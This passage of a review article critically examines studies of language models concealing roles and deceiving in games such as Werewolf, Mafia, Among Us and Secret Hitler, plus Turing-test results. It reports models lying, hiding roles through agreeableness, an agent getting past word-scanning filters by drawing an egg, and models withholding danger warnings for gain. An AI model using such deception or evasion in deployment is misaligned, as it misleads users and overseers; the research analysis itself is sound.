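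The published results don't show whether MaKTO blended in with the human players, because they report how often judges called each of four models a machine but not how often they called people machines. The rate for MaKTO was 48.9%. Ye and colleagues say that this is below chance and that MaKTO passed a specialised Turing test, but guessing gives 50% only if judges call half of all players machines. If the judges mistook 10% of the human players for machines, they suspected MaKTO almost five times as often as they suspected a person, and it clearly failed to blend in. MaKTO blended in only if the rate for people was also close to 49%.

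MaKTO was harder to recognise than GPT-4o, the model used for the agents in the Mafia study by Kao, Vats and Davis.

Cicero's results have a similar problem. Wongkamjan and colleagues told the players in advance that machines were taking part, and asked them throughout the game which opponents they thought were machines. Their average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and even first-time players reached 0.77. The researchers concluded that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such programs exist.

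However, about two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score measures how well players found the copies, a player who called every opponent a machine would have scored about 0.8, and one who guessed by coin toss would have scored about 0.57. The rise could therefore mean that players learned to recognise Cicero, or that they became more willing to call any opponent a machine.

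The players' behaviour is better evidence that they could tell Cicero from people. They marked as lies 273 of the roughly 5,150 messages they sent to Cicero (5.3%), compared with 45 of the roughly 2,280 they sent to other people (2.0%). They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from people. They probably recognised many of the copies of Cicero, lied to them more freely and trusted them less. They were bad at detecting lies, though, and spotted only five of the lies that people told one another.

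### Keeping up a deception

People who played against Cicero had good reason to trust it more than they did. Wongkamjan and colleagues wrote a program that compared what players promised with the moves they then submitted. It flagged a broken promise in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flagged cases were real broken promises, so these rates are rough. They also measure how often Cicero misled people, not how well it could have. Cicero chose its moves first and then wrote messages to match, so most of its promises were accurate when it sent them.

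Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Before each round of negotiation, players recorded the moves they planned to make. An attempt to persuade a player counted as successful if the player then made a suggested move that hadn't been in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Players who suspected they were talking to a machine may have discounted its advice, so this gap may partly reflect Cicero's failure to pass as human.

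The game Secret Hitler tests more directly whether a player can keep up a deception. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) had models play a version with three liberals, one fascist and one Hitler, who is on the fascist side. The fascist and Hitler know each other's roles, while the liberals know only their own. In each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everybody votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president secretly draws three policy cards and discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the remaining two. A chancellor who enacts a fascist policy can always claim to have had no choice. The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three are in place.

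Bauer tested five models that anyone can download: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, and DeepSeek's R1 Distill, a version of Llama trained to reason step by step. Each played at least 100 games with four simple bots. Bauer compared these games with records from a website where experienced people play each other.

| Player | Games won as the fascist | Games won as Hitler |
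|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.0% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.4% | 86.2% |
| R1 Distill 70B | 59.3% | 97.0% |
| People | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Bauer concludes that models are poor at long-term deception. Four of the five models did worse than people as the fascist, and R1 Distill did about as well. But all five did much better than people as Hitler, who also has to hide his role. Bauer's explanation is that Hitler's best strategy is to behave like the most agreeable liberal at the table, which is close to how companies train their models to behave. The ordinary fascist has to mislead the others more actively. The models may therefore be good at hiding a role by being agreeable but bad at hiding one by actively misleading other players.

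Two other measures support Bauer's conclusion. After each round, Llama 3.3 read what a player had said and done, and guessed the player's role. A player got full marks if Llama answered "liberal" or "unknown", and half marks if it confused the fascist with Hitler. The average of these marks, called the Deception Retention Rate, fell as the game went on. It was lowest for the models that reason step by step, whose private reasoning sometimes appeared in the public chat and revealed their plans. Llama did better, but it was also the judge and may have rated its own way of talking as less suspicious. The second measure estimates how much each player's actions help or harm their side, much as a chess program evaluates a position. When playing the fascist or Hitler, most models on average made their own side's position worse.

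The best-known figure from the study is less convincing. Games with models lasted 7.6 to 8.4 rounds on average, while human games lasted 12.9. Bauer attributes the difference of about 40% to the models' failure to keep up a deception. Yet between 56% and 68% of the games with models ended when the players elected Hitler chancellor, compared with about 50% of human games. The hiding side wins when this happens, so an early end often meant that the deception had worked. Bauer's other explanation, that models agree too readily, is better. Depending on the model, they voted for 55% to 95% of proposed governments, while people voted for 53%. Most human games also had seven players, while the model games had five.

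A bigger limitation is that only bots tried to catch these models. The bots scored how much they trusted each player and updated that score based on the player's actions, such as enacting a fascist policy. Even good lies in the chat could hardly change their votes. The win rates therefore mostly measure how well a model chose its actions, and can't show whether it would have fooled the experienced players who supplied the human baseline.

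### Do agreeable models make better wolves?

He, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, that an agreeable manner can help a player hide. They gave models a questionnaire called DecisionQE, which places each model on a scale from accommodating to assertive, and then had them play Werewolf with two wolves, a seer, a witch and four villagers. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, to Gemini 3.5 and DeepSeek V4, which came out in 2026.

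When models got their roles at random, the more accommodating ones won 54% to 57% of their games and the more assertive ones won 40% to 51%. The researchers then fixed who played which role in six line-ups and ran 20 games with each. The wolves won 9 out of 20 games in two line-ups where they were accommodating, but only 2 out of 20 in two where they were assertive. The other players were also worse at working out each player's role when the wolves were accommodating.

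He and colleagues explain this by how much attention a player attracts. An assertive wolf accuses others, defends itself and tries to steer the discussion, which gives everyone a reason to examine what it says. An accommodating wolf goes along with suspicions that others have already raised. Being accommodating also helps an honest player, who learns more by listening, so agreeableness alone would be hard to treat as a warning sign.

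The difference between 9 wins and 2 is too large to dismiss as luck, especially since it appeared twice, but the remaining line-ups weaken the pattern. Judging by the published scores for guessing roles, the wolves in one of the successful line-ups were GLM and Doubao, the two models with the most accommodating scores. The same pair won only 4 of 20 games as wolves in a third line-up. Across all six line-ups, accommodating wolves won 22 of 60 games and assertive wolves won 9 of 60. The difference is still clear but smaller, and the other players evidently mattered too.

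The assertive wolves may also have lost for reasons unrelated to assertiveness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 were the wolves in both line-ups where the wolves won only two games. GPT-3.5 is far older and weaker than most of the other models, so it may have played badly. He and colleagues print two games with this pair. On the first day of each, both wolves said another player's view looked like "agenda-setting", a phrase nobody else used that day. A player who noticed this could have found both wolves at once, however assertive or accommodating they were.

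It is also unclear whether the questionnaire measures assertiveness. Models wrote 60 of its 70 questions, and many have a textbook answer. Examples include what the six basic principles of influence are and why people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. A model trained on the research can choose the answer that counts as persuasive without being assertive in conversation. All the models scored between 86 and 95 out of 100. People generally scored lower, which He and colleagues take to mean that people are more accommodating, but people may just know less psychology.

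### One person among seven models

He and colleagues then replaced one of the eight models with a person. They recruited 20 people, kept the 12 who met their conditions, and ran ten games with a human wolf and ten with a human on the villagers' side. The wolves won 8 of the 10 games with a human wolf. They had won 9 of 20 games, or 45%, in the line-up of models used for comparison.

This result suggests that people hide among models better than models do, the opposite of what Kao, Vats and Davis concluded, but ten games are too few to show it. With 8 wins in 10, the true win rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If a human wolf made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 45% and 80%, the researchers would have needed about 30 games of each kind. The result for villagers is even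 less certain. They won 7 of 10 games with a human on their side and 18 of 20 without one, and chance would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time.

Playing more games would not fully fix the comparison, because the two kinds of game also differed in other ways. The wolves in the comparison line-up were GLM and Doubao, whereas in the two printed games with a human wolf, the human's partner was GPT-4.1 in one and DeepSeek in the other. The extra wins could have come from a better partner or from weaker players in other roles.

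In one of these games, the human wolf claimed to be the seer on the first day and accused the real seer on the second. Four of the six remaining players then voted the human out, including two who had just spoken in the human's favour. GPT-4.1 carried on as the only wolf and won on the fourth day. The game counts as a win for a team with a human wolf, even though the human was caught and only the model stayed hidden. In the other game, the human pretended to be an ordinary villager and received no votes on either of the first two days.

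### The results side by side

The last column shows which way each result points, and where the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion.

| Study | Model | Opponents | Measure | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhaus and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | People | Hiding a role: games won | About the same as people | Level, but few games as mafia |
| Eckhaus and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | People who knew a machine was playing | Passing as human: players who named the machine | 59.6%; guessing gives about 15% | Model easy to spot |
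| Ye and colleagues | MaKTO | Experienced people | Hiding a role: games won as wolves | 7 of 10; human wolves won 5 of 10 against MaKTO | Slightly favours the model, but could be luck |
| Ye and colleagues | MaKTO | Experienced people | Passing as human: how often judges called it a machine | 48.9%; GPT-4o 76.6% | Harder to spot than GPT-4o; no rate for people |
| Bauer | Five open models | Simple bots | Hiding a role: games won as the fascist | 24% to 59%; people 57.7% | Mostly favours people, who faced other opponents |
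| Bauer | Five open models | Simple bots | Hiding a role: games won as Hitler | 80% to 97%; people 54.5% | Favours models, with the same reservation |
| He and colleagues | Seven models with one person | Each other | Hiding a role: games won by the wolves | 8 of 10 with a human wolf; 9 of 20 without | Favours people, but could be luck |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Cicero (2022) | People who knew machines were playing | Passing as human: F-score for spotting Cicero | 0.81 by the end | Model probably recognisable |
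| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Cicero (2022) | People who knew machines were playing | Deceiving: messages with a broken promise | 0.76%; people 1.5% | People broke more promises |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Cicero (2022) | People who knew machines were playing | Persuading: successful attempts | 10.9%; people 21.1% | Favours people |

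## How do models conceal a role, and what gives them away?

Games in which every player is a language model can show how a secret role changes what a model says, because researchers can run thousands of them and know every player's role. In the games studied so far, deceivers talk only slightly differently from the other players, and the signs they give are so weak that other players often accuse the innocent instead. These games can't show whether models hide a role better than people, because no people play in them.

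### Vague talk in Among Us

In the video game Among Us, crewmates do chores while hidden impostors try to kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors meet to talk and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports 1,100 games of a text version played by copies of Meta's Llama 3.2, with four to eight players per game. Every survivor could speak three times in each meeting.

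The researchers had Google's Gemini sort deceptive statements into three kinds. Falsification means stating something known to be false, such as when an agent claims to have been in one room after just killing someone in another. Concealment means leaving out a relevant fact. Equivocation means being vague, such as when an agent claims to have been near a room without really seeing what happened there. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

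Two people labelled 50 statements to check Gemini's coding. They agreed with each other on 73%, and Gemini agreed with people on 86%. Gemini gave 87.2% of all statements the same label in three separate runs. But if falsification is as rare as Gemini's labels suggest, a sample of 50 would contain about one case, so the check hardly tests whether Gemini recognises lies. Lies are also hard to recognise from text alone. An alibi is false only if the speaker was somewhere else, so a coder who doesn't compare each statement with the record of the game may count many lies as something milder.

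Gemini seems to have labelled the crewmates' statements as well, and equivocation was the main label there too. Crewmates have no guilty role to hide, so the 91.2% may reflect how Llama 3.2 talks in meetings more than how it deceives.

A second coding of the same conversations supports the same conclusion. Gemini classed 98% of all statements as directives, which are suggestions or requests such as "Let's all check Electrical next." An agent that mostly makes suggestions has little opportunity to lie, since a suggestion is neither true nor false. Impostors did assert facts more often than crewmates, in 1.7% of their statements compared with 0.5%. A factual assertion is therefore a sign of the role, but an impostor who speaks three times in a meeting would make one in only about one meeting in twenty. This second coding is also less reliable than the first, because Gemini gave only 40.9% of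 statements the same label in all three runs.

Milkowski and Weninger conclude that impostors become more evasive as suspicion grows, because equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56). But more ejections require more meetings, which produce more statements of every kind, so a simple count of vague statements would rise even if nobody became more evasive. The researchers also write that impostors shifted towards factual claims just before the others ejected them. But the rate they give for this, 1.2%, is higher than the crewmates' rate and lower than the impostors' overall rate of 1.7%.

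None of the three kinds of deception predicted which side won. The numbers of impostors and ejections mattered much more. Milkowski and Weninger take this to mean that vagueness protects an impostor but doesn't win the game. However, equivocation made up 93.4% of deceptive statements in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, so the games may have varied too little to reveal a benefit. If the crewmates are just as vague, vagueness at least doesn't make an impostor stand out.

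### What wolves sound like

Cui and colleagues studied a more varied set of players, with 12 models playing 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Each game had three ordinary wolves, a wolf king who can shoot someone when he dies, four ordinary villagers, and a seer, witch, hunter and guard. They compared only the ordinary wolves with the ordinary villagers, because special roles affect what players talk about. A seer, for example, has to report whom she inspected, so a comparison of all wolves with all innocent players would partly reflect differences in their duties.

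Simple classifiers trained on the players' speeches showed how serious this problem is. One distinguished the wolves' side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. Another distinguished innocent players with special roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although nobody in that comparison was a wolf. A researcher who saw only the first result could easily have mistaken that classifier for a working lie detector. Both figures may be too high, because speeches from the same game could appear in both the training and the test data.

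The restricted comparison left 1,394 speeches by wolves and 1,791 by villagers. Cui and colleagues scored each speech with a dictionary of 12 categories, counting roughly how many listed words it contained per 100 words. They then adjusted the scores for the speech's length and the model that wrote it.

Wolves scored higher on both certainty (by 0.074) and uncertainty (by 0.072). Both can be higher because the scores are averages over many speeches, and a wolf may be emphatic about one player's guilt in one speech and hedge about its own vote in the next. The differences are too small for any player to notice by reading the chat. A gap of 0.074 is about one extra word of certainty in 1,350 words, and the platform cut speeches off at 240 characters, so a wolf would need at least five or six full-length speeches to produce that extra word.

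Wolves also mentioned other players more and used less aggressive language. Their less aggressive language fits the finding by He, Huang and colleagues that accommodating wolves did better than assertive ones.

Cui and colleagues also tested directly whether a role changes how a model talks. They took 200 points in real games where a villager had been about to speak, and had six models write three versions of the next speech from the same public conversation. The model was an ordinary villager in the first version, a wolf told to speak as a villager in the second, and a wolf told to avoid suspicion in the third. Both wolf versions scored higher on certainty than the villager version. The wolf told to speak as a villager scored 0.164 higher, about twice the gap found in the games. So the secret role affected the speech even when the model was told to sound innocent, though the instruction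 to imitate a villager may itself have caused some of the difference, because the prompts changed the role and the speaking goal together.

### One word that looked like emotion

The wolves also scored 0.139 higher than the villagers for emotional intensification in the dictionary analysis. By one measure, this was the clearest difference between the two groups. One possible explanation is that liars get nervous, and models trained on human writing may have learned to sound nervous when they lie.

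The emotion category contained 13 words. Cui and colleagues removed each in turn and recalculated the gap. It fell to 0.002 without *tai* ("too"), but stayed between 0.134 and 0.146 without any one of the other 12. Removing *tai* also eliminated the emotional difference in the experiment with matched speeches.

When two players both claimed to have inspected player 5, one wolf called this *tai qiao*, "too much of a coincidence". In a 50-word speech, that one use of *tai* would add 2 points to the emotion score, about 14 times the average gap between wolves and villagers. But the wolf was weighing two competing claims, and the phrase doesn't show that it was agitated or that its accusation was false. Another wolf used *tai* in a mild hedge, *bu tai zhichi*, "does not really support". A villager called somebody's vote *tai lipu*, "too absurd". Since *lipu* is also on the list, the villager's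 phrase would count twice and the first wolf's only once.

The dictionary did show a difference between the roles, because wolves used *tai* ("too") more often. Wolves may simply have more reason to question what others say, and "too" is useful for that, so it would be a mistake to call the difference emotion. A detector that relied on the word would work in these games for a reason its designers had misunderstood, and it could fail if villagers had more claims to question.

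Cui and colleagues also had three people who knew the game rate 392 speeches without seeing the players' roles. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the dictionary's emotion scores (0.157). On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated wolves 0.19 points more emotional, so wolves may sound more emotional after all, in ways the dictionary doesn't measure. The largest difference was in overcompensation, meaning defences longer than the situation called for, which they rated 0.42 points higher in wolves. Wolves also presented themselves as fair or reliable more often and talked more about themselves. The dictionary's category for defensive words had shown no difference, perhaps because an excessive defence needs no particular vocabulary.

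These human ratings come closest to describing what gives a wolf away, but they probably overstate how well the traits distinguish wolves from villagers. Two language models had first rated about 1,000 speeches on eight traits, and the researchers chose most of the traits for the human study because they had distinguished the two roles in the models' ratings.

The five models that judged single speeches were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, but they had help that a player in the game lacks. Before each judgment, they saw two labelled speeches by wolves and two by villagers, all written by the same model in other games. Even with this help, a judge who was right 65% of the time about each role would correctly identify about two of three wolves and wrongly accuse one or two of four villagers. In an earlier test that included the wolf king, one of the judges also tended to call speakers innocent,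 as people do in lie-detection studies. It recognised 85% to 100% of the innocent speakers but only 35% to 70% of the wolves, depending on which model was speaking.

### Answering an accuser

In Mini-Mafia, the three-way argument from *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, the killer's task is closer to persuasion than to blending in. A wolf in a large group may escape close attention, but the killer in Mini-Mafia can't, because the detective already knows who the killer is. Only the villager knows nothing. The players talk for two rounds and then vote. Normally the killer and the detective accuse each other and the villager decides between them, so the killer needs to be more convincing than an honest accuser.

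The game separates three abilities by giving each model a score for each role. The formula for the killer's chance of winning, *p*, is

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), *m* is the killer's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and *v* is the villager's skill at detecting. If the killer and the detective are equally good, the killer wins half the time. If the detective's score is 1 higher and *v* is 1, the killer wins 27% of games. With a villager whose *v* is 2, the figure falls to 12%.

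The last score, *v*, measures how strongly a villager responds to the more skilful speaker, whoever that is, so it is less like lie detection than its name suggests. If the killer is the better speaker by 1, a villager with a *v* of 2 lets the killer win 88% of the time, while one with a *v* of 0 votes at random and lets the killer win half the time.

The researchers fitted these scores to 14,000 games among ten models. On combinations of players held out of the fitting, the formula's squared error was 76.6% lower than that of a constant guess. The published win counts can also be added up directly. Each figure in the table comes from 500 games in which the model played one role and five different line-ups filled the other two roles.

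| Model | Won as killer | Won as detective | Won as villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 74.0% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 50.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 67.8% | 59.0% |
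| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 22.6% | 56.0% |

Gaps of less than about six points could be luck, so the top four killers are effectively tied. Models that did well in one role often did poorly in another. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best killers, but as the villager it was right only 50.6% of the time, no better than a coin toss. GPT-5 Mini was a mediocre killer but the best detective, because it announced what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of games. Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games as the detective.

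Nearly all the killers accused the detective in return. How well this worked depended heavily on the opponents. Averaged over all ten killers, the win rate was 48.6% when Mistral 7B played both other roles and 8.8% when Grok 3 Mini did. Changing the opponents mattered about twice as much as replacing the worst killer with the best. Killers also won more often when they spoke last (41.5% of games, compared with 35.4% overall).

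Which models deceive best also depends on the prompt. When the researchers replaced their roughly 800-word instructions with a 12-word version, the models' new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.5.

### When innocent players look guilty

In one Mini-Mafia game, the detective immediately named the killer and asked for votes. The killer called the claim suspiciously convenient. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective but then voted against the detective, and the killer won. In another game, the detective referred to itself by name, as if it were somebody else. Claude Sonnet 4 found this strange and voted against the detective. The killers did little to win these games, because the villager distrusted an honest player for reasons unrelated to the killing.

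The same thing happened when agents had to do more than talk and vote. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes an experiment in the AI Village, where 12 agents based on different models were asked to build a computer game together. Each agent had its own computer, and all of them shared a group chat. Every morning each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day and tried to slip references to eggs into the game unnoticed. The agents could call four meetings a day to vote out suspects.

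GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 concluded that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in a script by GPT-5. All the other agents agreed and voted GPT-5 out, though it had never been a saboteur. With a six-sided die, any given agent had a five in six chance of being innocent that day, and a pattern in blank spaces was very weak evidence against those odds. But the accusation sounded specific, and the agents had already been suspicious of GPT-5 for a day.

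Among the real saboteurs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave itself away by announcing its plan in the group chat. The more capable models made fewer mistakes and tried harder to hide their sabotage. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, defended adding omelettes to the game, but Gemini 3.1 didn't accept its explanation. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added an egg without being caught, each on its second attempt. The other agents had built filters that scanned new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 drew the egg as a shape instead. Concealment here depended on working out what the others were checking, which is a different skill from sounding innocent. The dice made some agents saboteur more than once and others never, so the results are only examples and can't be used to rank the models.

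*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) reports a more systematic version of the same error. Players labelled their own statements as deceptive or not, and observers judged the statements separately. Observers flagged wolves as deceptive less often than the wolves' own labels did, and flagged honest villagers more often than the villagers' labels did. Self-labels are a weak standard, though. In the Werewolf games in *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, wolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, but *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that this figure relies on the speakers' own reports of whether they were being honest.

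Honest warnings can backfire too. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four agents chose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room" that cost points. Only one agent knew which room was which. Some of the others questioned its truthful warning, and they entered the death room twice as often as those who didn't question it.

All of this helps a deceiver. Each vote against an innocent player is one fewer against the guilty one, and in Mafia it also brings the killers closer to winning. A model with ordinary acting skills can therefore stay hidden among other models, as long as they are bad at judging one another.

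### Do stronger models hide better?

The claim that models with greater general ability deceive better goes back at least to O'Gara (2023), who tested four OpenAI models in *Hoodwinked*, a text game where players search a house for a key while one of them tries to kill the rest. After each murder, the survivors make one statement each and vote on whom to banish. The figures, ordered from the weakest model to the strongest, are how often the other players banished the killer, so a low figure means the killer did well.

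| Other players | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared every pair of killers against the same opponents, and the stronger model did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons. He suggests that stronger models deceive better in the discussion. They killed in front of witnesses about as often as weaker models did, and the witnesses voted against them almost as readily. But players who hadn't seen the murder, and so depended on what others told them, were less likely to vote against the stronger killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

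Discussion could mislead even players who knew who the killer was. When GPT-3 Curie had witnessed a murder, it voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% of the time after one. Discussion still hurt the killer overall, because witnesses could tell the other players what they had seen.

Sixteen of the stronger model's 18 wins came from comparing GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with one of the two GPT-3 models, where the later model always did better. In the other eight comparisons, which were between Ada and Curie or between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the stronger model did better only twice. The experiment therefore shows one large improvement between generations of models, but no steady rise with ability.

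Mini-Mafia reports similar results for newer models. The three smallest, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, won 20% to 27% of their games as killers, and the best four won 35% to 40%. But one of those four was Grok 3 Mini, a cheap, lightweight model, which did about as well as Claude Opus 4.1. A killer seems to need some basic competence, since it must avoid announcing its plans and must answer accusations sensibly. Beyond that, more capable models weren't reliably better killers.

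Strong models have a clearer advantage in other tournaments. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf contest among seven models. Each pair played ten matches, and each model received separate ratings as a wolf and as a villager. GPT-5 came first. According to The Decoder, it successfully manipulated the villagers 93% of the time on both days of play, while GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, managed 14% on the first day and 0% on the second. Most models deceived less successfully as a game went on, because the other players had more to compare their words with.

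Google's Werewolf leaderboard is newer but gives less evidence about hiding. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in January 2026. The rating combines games as a wolf and as a villager, and the skill Kelly describes, noticing when a player's votes contradict its claims, is mostly useful to villagers. *Game Arena* (2026) reports that models are instructed to put their team's victory above their own survival, so a wolf could raise its rating by letting itself get caught to protect a partner.

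A model may win hidden-role games mainly because it is good at detection. In a small test described in *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals*, Grok 4.1 Fast won far more games than four weaker models, but the author concludes that it was better at spotting the hidden player than at being one. Losing doesn't necessarily show poor concealment either. *Triadic Werewolf* adds a Jester, who wins by getting voted out. GPT-4.1 lost at least 90% of its games as a wolf, and in 13 of 20 games the wolves themselves voted the Jester out on the first day. Those losses came from a foolish vote and don't show whether anyone had identified the wolves.

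A model's strength could also affect how often it chooses to deceive, apart from how well it hides. In Four Bridges, nobody told the agent that knew where the death room was to mislead the others, but it could gain by doing so because an agent alone in a food room scored more than one that shared. Casey and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 in this role, with 49 runs each, and counted staying silent about the danger as deception. The models deceived in 73% of runs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did so in every run and the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 in 59%, but among OpenAI's three models, the one in the middle for capability had the lowest rate, 6%. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, deception almost disappeared in six of the eight models. Players of Mafia and Werewolf always know that someone is hiding something, so a model's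 record in those games may be a poor guide to what it does when nobody suspects it.

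## Can people tell a model from a person in chat?

In a short text chat, people usually can't tell a stranger from a recent language model instructed to play a suitable character. Without the character, the same models fool far fewer people. Judges also seem to do better when they share surroundings with the others in the chat, or know the person a model is imitating. In the Mafia games run by Eckhaus and colleagues, 59.6% of players identified the model, but it was a small one.

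### The three-party test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to convince the judge that they are human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as the judge and the person being judged. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes before choosing which one was with the person. The median game had only eight messages.

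This format provides the human baseline that was missing for the Werewolf model MaKTO. Judges always compare a machine with a person, so suspecting everybody doesn't help them. The comparison matters because people don't always pass as human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges in an earlier one-on-one test accepted real people as human only 66% of the time.

The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human. It includes a later experiment by Jones and Bergen with a 15-minute limit.

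| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

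Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the five-minute games when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With a plainer prompt that left out this persona, they chose it in 36% of games, which wasn't reliably better than ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules for matching and replacing words. The plainer prompt still included instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test, along with recent news and facts about the game.

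The persona therefore mattered more than the choice of model. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models, so 73% reflects a good prompt rather than a typical one. They argue that this doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions. They are right if the question is whether a machine can pass, since anyone who wants a bot to pass can also try several prompts. But telling the models to seem human wasn't enough, and they also needed instructions on how to do it.

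Some of the passes are weaker evidence than others. A machine passes if its score isn't significantly below 50%, which is easier with fewer games. GPT-4.5 without a persona passed against the online workers after winning 32 of 76 games, or 42%. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is stronger, because its score was significantly above 50% in both groups. ELIZA's poor scores do show that the judges weren't simply guessing.

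### More human than the humans

A machine can beat people at seeming human because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real stranger does. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

GPT-4.5's score of 73% also means that, in a sense, the judges could tell the two witnesses apart. If the model had written exactly like a random participant, it would have scored 50%. The judges noticed a difference but misread it, so reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. By this reasoning, Llama, at 56%, came closer to being indistinguishable from a person than GPT-4.5 did.

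Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. A lively, slangy student might beat most other students in the same test, and nobody would conclude that the student isn't human. This reply works well for a single game, but less well for a bot that plays the same character in thousands of conversations, because people could learn to recognise the character.

A machine could win by superficial tricks alone if judges have wrong ideas about how people write. If they wrongly believe that slang is a sign of humanity, a machine that uses slang will beat people who don't, and the human witnesses had no instructions to use any. Jones and Bergen argue that such tricks can't be enough, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. But they also suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had played the same introverted 19-year-old.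 An experiment with coached human witnesses would show how much of the 73% comes from the character and how much from the model.

All of these results are for typed text, where a machine's voice can't reveal it. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that talk. Listeners took GPT-4o for a human in 25.9% of its English responses, compared with 86.7% for human speakers. The best English score for any system was 37.8%.

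### Which questions worked

According to Jones and Bergen, judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or personal details. In 50% of games, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had expected.

Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. Both approaches were rare, and the judges who used them may have been more skilful anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Models are trained on a lot of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce a convincing answer.

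The most reliable reasons that judges gave concerned how a witness handled questions and what the witness didn't know. Not knowing something was a good sign that the witness was human. To pass as a person, a model has to avoid answering questions that most people couldn't, although chatbots normally answer them.

Age, self-reported knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no consistent effect on accuracy among either the students or the online workers. Across all the five-minute games, however, the students picked the person 61% of the time and the workers 47%, a gap too large to be luck.

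One explanation is shared context. Students could ask each other about campus slang or where to have lunch, and a model would have trouble answering. But the students were more accurate with all but one of the question types Jones and Bergen recorded, including ones unrelated to the campus, so they may just have been better judges. The student witnesses were also closer in age to the persona, so the persona's slang may have given the machine less of an advantage over them. This wouldn't explain why students also did better against the machines without a persona.

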